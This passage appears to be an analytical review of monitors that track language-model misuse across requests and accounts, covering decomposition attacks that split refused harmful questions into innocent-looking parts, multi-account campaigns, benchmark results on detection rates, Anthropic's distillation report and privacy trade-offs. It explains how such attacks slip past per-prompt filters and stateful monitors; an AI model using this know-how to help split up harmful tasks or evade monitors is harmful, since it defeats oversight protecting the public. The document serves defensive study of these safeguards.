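Speed is the main practical limit. With 10,000 stored queries, an answer took up to 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, and the time grew in proportion to the number stored, so a million would take 40 to 60 seconds. A scanner that receives 100 files a second would reach 10,000 queries in under two minutes, so a busy service would have to choose between a slow monitor and a very short query history. Storage is not a problem, although the reported 0.08 MB for 10,000 queries seems too low. That is eight bytes per query, while a plain list of 10,000 ones and zeros takes 1,250 bytes.

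Network intrusion detectors face similar attacks, in which the attacker changes features such as traffic timing. *Deep Neural Mobile Networking* (Zhang, 2020) includes query detection among the defences against these attacks, along with adversarial training and voting by several models.

### What counts as failure for a language model

The definition of an adversarial example fits only some of the ways a language model can fail. It best fits a *missed classification*, in which a model used as a filter passes a message it should have caught. In that case the model outputs a label, as a malware detector does. The definition also fits a *wrong answer* fairly well if rewording a question without changing its meaning turns a correct reply into an incorrect one.

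A *prohibited answer* gives help that the provider's rules forbid. The request doesn't have to resemble any other request, so there may be no original input and no perturbation limit. Harm may also come from several permitted answers that someone combines into something the model would have refused to provide.

An open-ended reply can also reveal far more than a label. A label chosen from 1,000 classes carries at most 10 bits of information, while a 300-word reply could carry almost 4,000 bits if each word could be any of 10,000. Real text carries much less because it is predictable, but a reply can still reveal what the model has learned, how it reasons and which part of a request triggered a refusal.

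The attacker may also want the replies themselves. Someone copying a language model can use every reply as a training example, so if a monitor detects the copying after 20 queries, the attacker already has 20 examples. In a search for an adversarial image, by contrast, the replies are of little use until the search succeeds.

Monitoring replies as well as requests would help the operator recognise what the model has disclosed, but it slows the service. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that the operator must either hold back the text until the monitor has checked it or start sending text that the operator can't take back.

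### Similar wording is weak evidence

Honest users of language models often send similar requests. They rephrase a question after a poor reply, their programs retry after an error, and companies put each customer's message into a fixed template. If a template has 500 words and each message has 20, the requests are about 96% identical. A monitor that flagged near-duplicate requests, as image monitors flag near-duplicate pictures, would repeatedly flag such a company.

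Conversely, requests that serve one harmful aim can have almost nothing in common. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites a case from OpenAI's February 2025 threat report, in which people used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and for answers to interview questions, which are different requests that each look like an ordinary applicant's.

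Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how a model's success on a harmful task changes when it sees the parts separately. They tested nine models on two tasks, with 1,080 runs in total. The success rate was 18.7% when all the parts came in one prompt, 26% when they came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each came in a separate conversation. The models refused less often when they saw less of the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 showed no meaningful increase in success rate. Another language model judged the results against a checklist with a 50% threshold, so a result could count as a success when only half-finished.

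### The 2025 benchmark for stateful defences

The benchmark by Brown and colleagues, which first appeared as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, tests whether a monitor can recognise a harmful task from its separate parts. Its questions had to be too hard for a weak model without safeguards, since an attacker could otherwise use that model and avoid the monitored service. They also had to be questions that well-guarded models refuse but strong models without such refusals can answer.

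The researchers generated 4,800 questions by rewriting ones from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge. They kept the 4,042 on which three strong models agreed about the answer, and then narrowed these to the 1,227 that a guarded model refused. After removing those that weak models could answer, they had 50 multiple-choice biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity. The agreed answers may sometimes be wrong, because the researchers used agreement between models in place of an expert's check.

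They measure harm as *misuse uplift*:

uplift = success rate with the strong model's help − success rate of the weak model alone

GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When a weak model split the questions into parts and combined GPT-5's replies, it answered 45.3% correctly, or 50.6% with an improved version of the method. Some of those answers could be lucky guesses, but the gap is large enough to show that refusing direct requests isn't sufficient.

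The detection tests compare parts of these refused questions with parts of WMDP questions, which guarded models answer freely. Brown and colleagues report the *AUC*, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful item higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Llama Guard, a small model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) but only 0.60 on the parts of split-up questions. Further training on examples of both attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

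Brown and colleagues then tried to detect harmful users instead of harmful prompts, with two kinds of memory. A *rolling window* shows the classifier a user's most recent prompts, fewer than 100 of them. It worked well when half of the prompts were harmful but failed when harmless ones greatly outnumbered them. A *buffer* keeps the 30 prompts that Llama Guard finds most suspicious, from a history of up to 400, and a model then judges them together:

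| Model that judges the prompts | AUC, one prompt at a time | AUC, whole buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard with further training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained much more, presumably because it was better at identifying how the prompts were related. But the buffer depends on the single-prompt scores it is meant to improve on. Suppose 10 of a user's 400 prompts are harmful. At an AUC of 0.76, an average of 94 harmless prompts score higher than a given harmful one, so many of the harmful prompts will never enter a 30-prompt buffer. Brown and colleagues found that diluting the harmful prompts still raised the false positive rate considerably for every classifier they tried.

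An AUC of 0.86 is far too low to justify banning people automatically. In 14% of pairs of one harmful and one harmless user, the harmless user looks more suspicious. The harmless users in this test were unusually hard to distinguish from the harmful ones because they also asked about parts of questions on hazardous subjects. Most customers of a real service would be easier to tell apart from attackers, but there are also far more of them, so even a low error rate could get many banned wrongly.

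### Recording what a user has obtained

Isak and Dressman propose tracking what a user has obtained instead of what the user seems to want. They argue that people can easily disguise their intentions, but that the code or text the model has produced is harder to disguise. They also object to monitors that keep a running summary of each user's history, because the summary may drop a harmless-looking piece that becomes important only when the user obtains another piece weeks later.

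Their monitor, Magnet, uses a list of components that experts have drawn up for each type of attack. Suppose one type has four components and the operator sets the threshold at 75%. Each conversation gets a list of four ones and zeros, and Magnet combines the lists by keeping every 1 that has ever appeared:

| Conversation | Components obtained | User's record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
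| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 40 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |

After conversation 40, the user has three of the four components, and Magnet flags the account. Harmless conversations can't dilute the record, and repeated conversations don't add to it.

However, the record never shrinks, so honest users will collect more ones the longer they keep their accounts. For example, a web developer may ask for a login form one year and for code that sends emails the next, and both are on the list for phishing. The operator could let old entries expire, but that would also help a patient attacker. Magnet can recognise only the types of attack on its list, and Isak and Dressman assume that each attacker uses a single user ID.

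### Comparing conversations across accounts

Davis Brown, who led the 2025 benchmark, also led *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), which drops that assumption. The monitor gives each request a suspicion score and turns it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then assigns the request to groups of related requests from all accounts. Comparing a request with the centre of each group is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

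This design also depends on similarity, but it compares meaning rather than wording, and only to choose what the language model reads. The extra reading noticeably delayed only about 1% of requests.

The researchers tested it on simulated cyberattacks spread over several accounts and hidden among harmless conversations. The false positive rate below is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something:

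| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Comparing accounts helps, but the false positive rate is high for a large service. At a rate of 1.47%, the monitor interrupts about 400 harmless conversations in a stream with 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 attack conversations. Detecting an attack may not stop it, because an attack counts as detected if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests.

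Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked successive versions for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. Related requests sometimes ended up in neighbouring groups, which delayed review, and doubtful cases stayed in memory too long, which caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems. The monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because the testers reused variants of the same prompt under different IDs. The researchers concede that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete parts of a task.

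Sun and colleagues show why no analysis of requests can remove this weakness entirely. Three accounts might each ask for one harmless-looking piece of a harmful program. The accounts could belong to one person who combines the replies, or to strangers who never meet. If the requests, times and account details are the same in both cases, any monitor must treat the cases alike, so it either lets the attacker through or blocks the strangers.

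Sun and colleagues tested ten monitors on 91 tasks, split into 365 pieces in total, and on 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They required a monitor to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too much. The study counts an attack as successful once the monitor has let through every piece, even if the replies don't work together, so the results measure the monitors' failures rather than completed harm.

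The two sets of results are compatible. The 2026 monitor of Brown and colleagues had a looser limit on false alarms, and the parts of its simulated attacks still shared features. In the tests of Sun and colleagues, honest users asked for the same things as the attackers. Their theory allows for a useful defence against an attacker who can't retry, if honest requests for sensitive pieces come from established accounts and attack requests come from new ones. An operator could then restrict new accounts, though this would also restrict honest newcomers.

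### What providers report

Providers have data that most academic researchers lack, such as payment records and network addresses. According to Brown and colleagues' 2026 paper, Anthropic reported in 2025 that attackers had used its coding tool against about thirty targets and had split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive work. Anthropic recognised the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

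Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed description of linked accounts. Distillation means training one model on another's replies. Developers commonly and legitimately use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using it to copy abilities from its model Claude. It attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, and says the campaigns used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

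That is about 670 exchanges per account, which may not stand out for a business customer. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but Anthropic says it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Honest users who share templates produce the same kind of repetition, so the other evidence matters a great deal. Anthropic says it linked the accounts through network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and synchronised timing, and in some cases through reports from other companies.

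Anthropic also says it detected the MiniMax campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. In response to the three campaigns, Anthropic built new classifiers and tools for detecting coordinated accounts, shared technical indicators with other companies and authorities, and tightened identity checks for the kinds of account the campaigns exploited most.

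Anthropic has an interest in making these claims, since it competes with the accused companies and uses the case to argue for export controls on computer chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports the figures as Anthropic's, not as its own findings. Anthropic's account shows that such monitoring can find large campaigns but not how reliably, because Anthropic gives no false positive rate and no estimate of the campaigns it missed. Khilar's independent tests, described earlier, found no usable detector for campaigns that make up a small share of the accounts. Anthropic's payment and network records may let it detect these campaigns better, but it has published no results that show whether they do.

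### Privacy, retention and linked accounts

An image monitor can store fingerprints and discard the pictures. Monitors for language models usually need to keep more, because detection depends on the combined meaning of the requests. The 2025 buffer keeps each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, which for an honest person may be questions about an illness, a crime or a family member's drug use. The 2026 monitor passes text from several accounts to a language model at once, so one customer's conversation can be used as evidence in a decision about another.

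Magnet could store much less, since its lists of ones and zeros don't contain the user's words. But the operator has to fill in each list while the conversation still exists. If experts later add a new type of attack, they can't check conversations the operator has deleted. Anthropic's report doesn't state how long the company keeps the records it used to link accounts.

Better identification would address the limit that Sun and colleagues describe. The possible remedies they list include reliable links between accounts and a cost for opening new ones. They also note that strong identity checks reduce access and privacy. A person without official documents might lose access, and someone with good reason to stay anonymous might stop asking sensitive questions.

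The records used to identify attackers also identify other users. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. The same kind of data could link an honest user's work and private accounts. Sharing indicators between companies makes mistakes more harmful, because if one provider wrongly links a customer to a campaign, that customer may then have trouble with the others.

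Linked accounts don't always belong to one person or serve one purpose. Students at a university may share a network address, and a family may share a payment card. According to Anthropic, one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Closing all those accounts would stop that part of the campaign but also cut off the reseller's other customers, some of whom may not have known the accounts were fraudulent.
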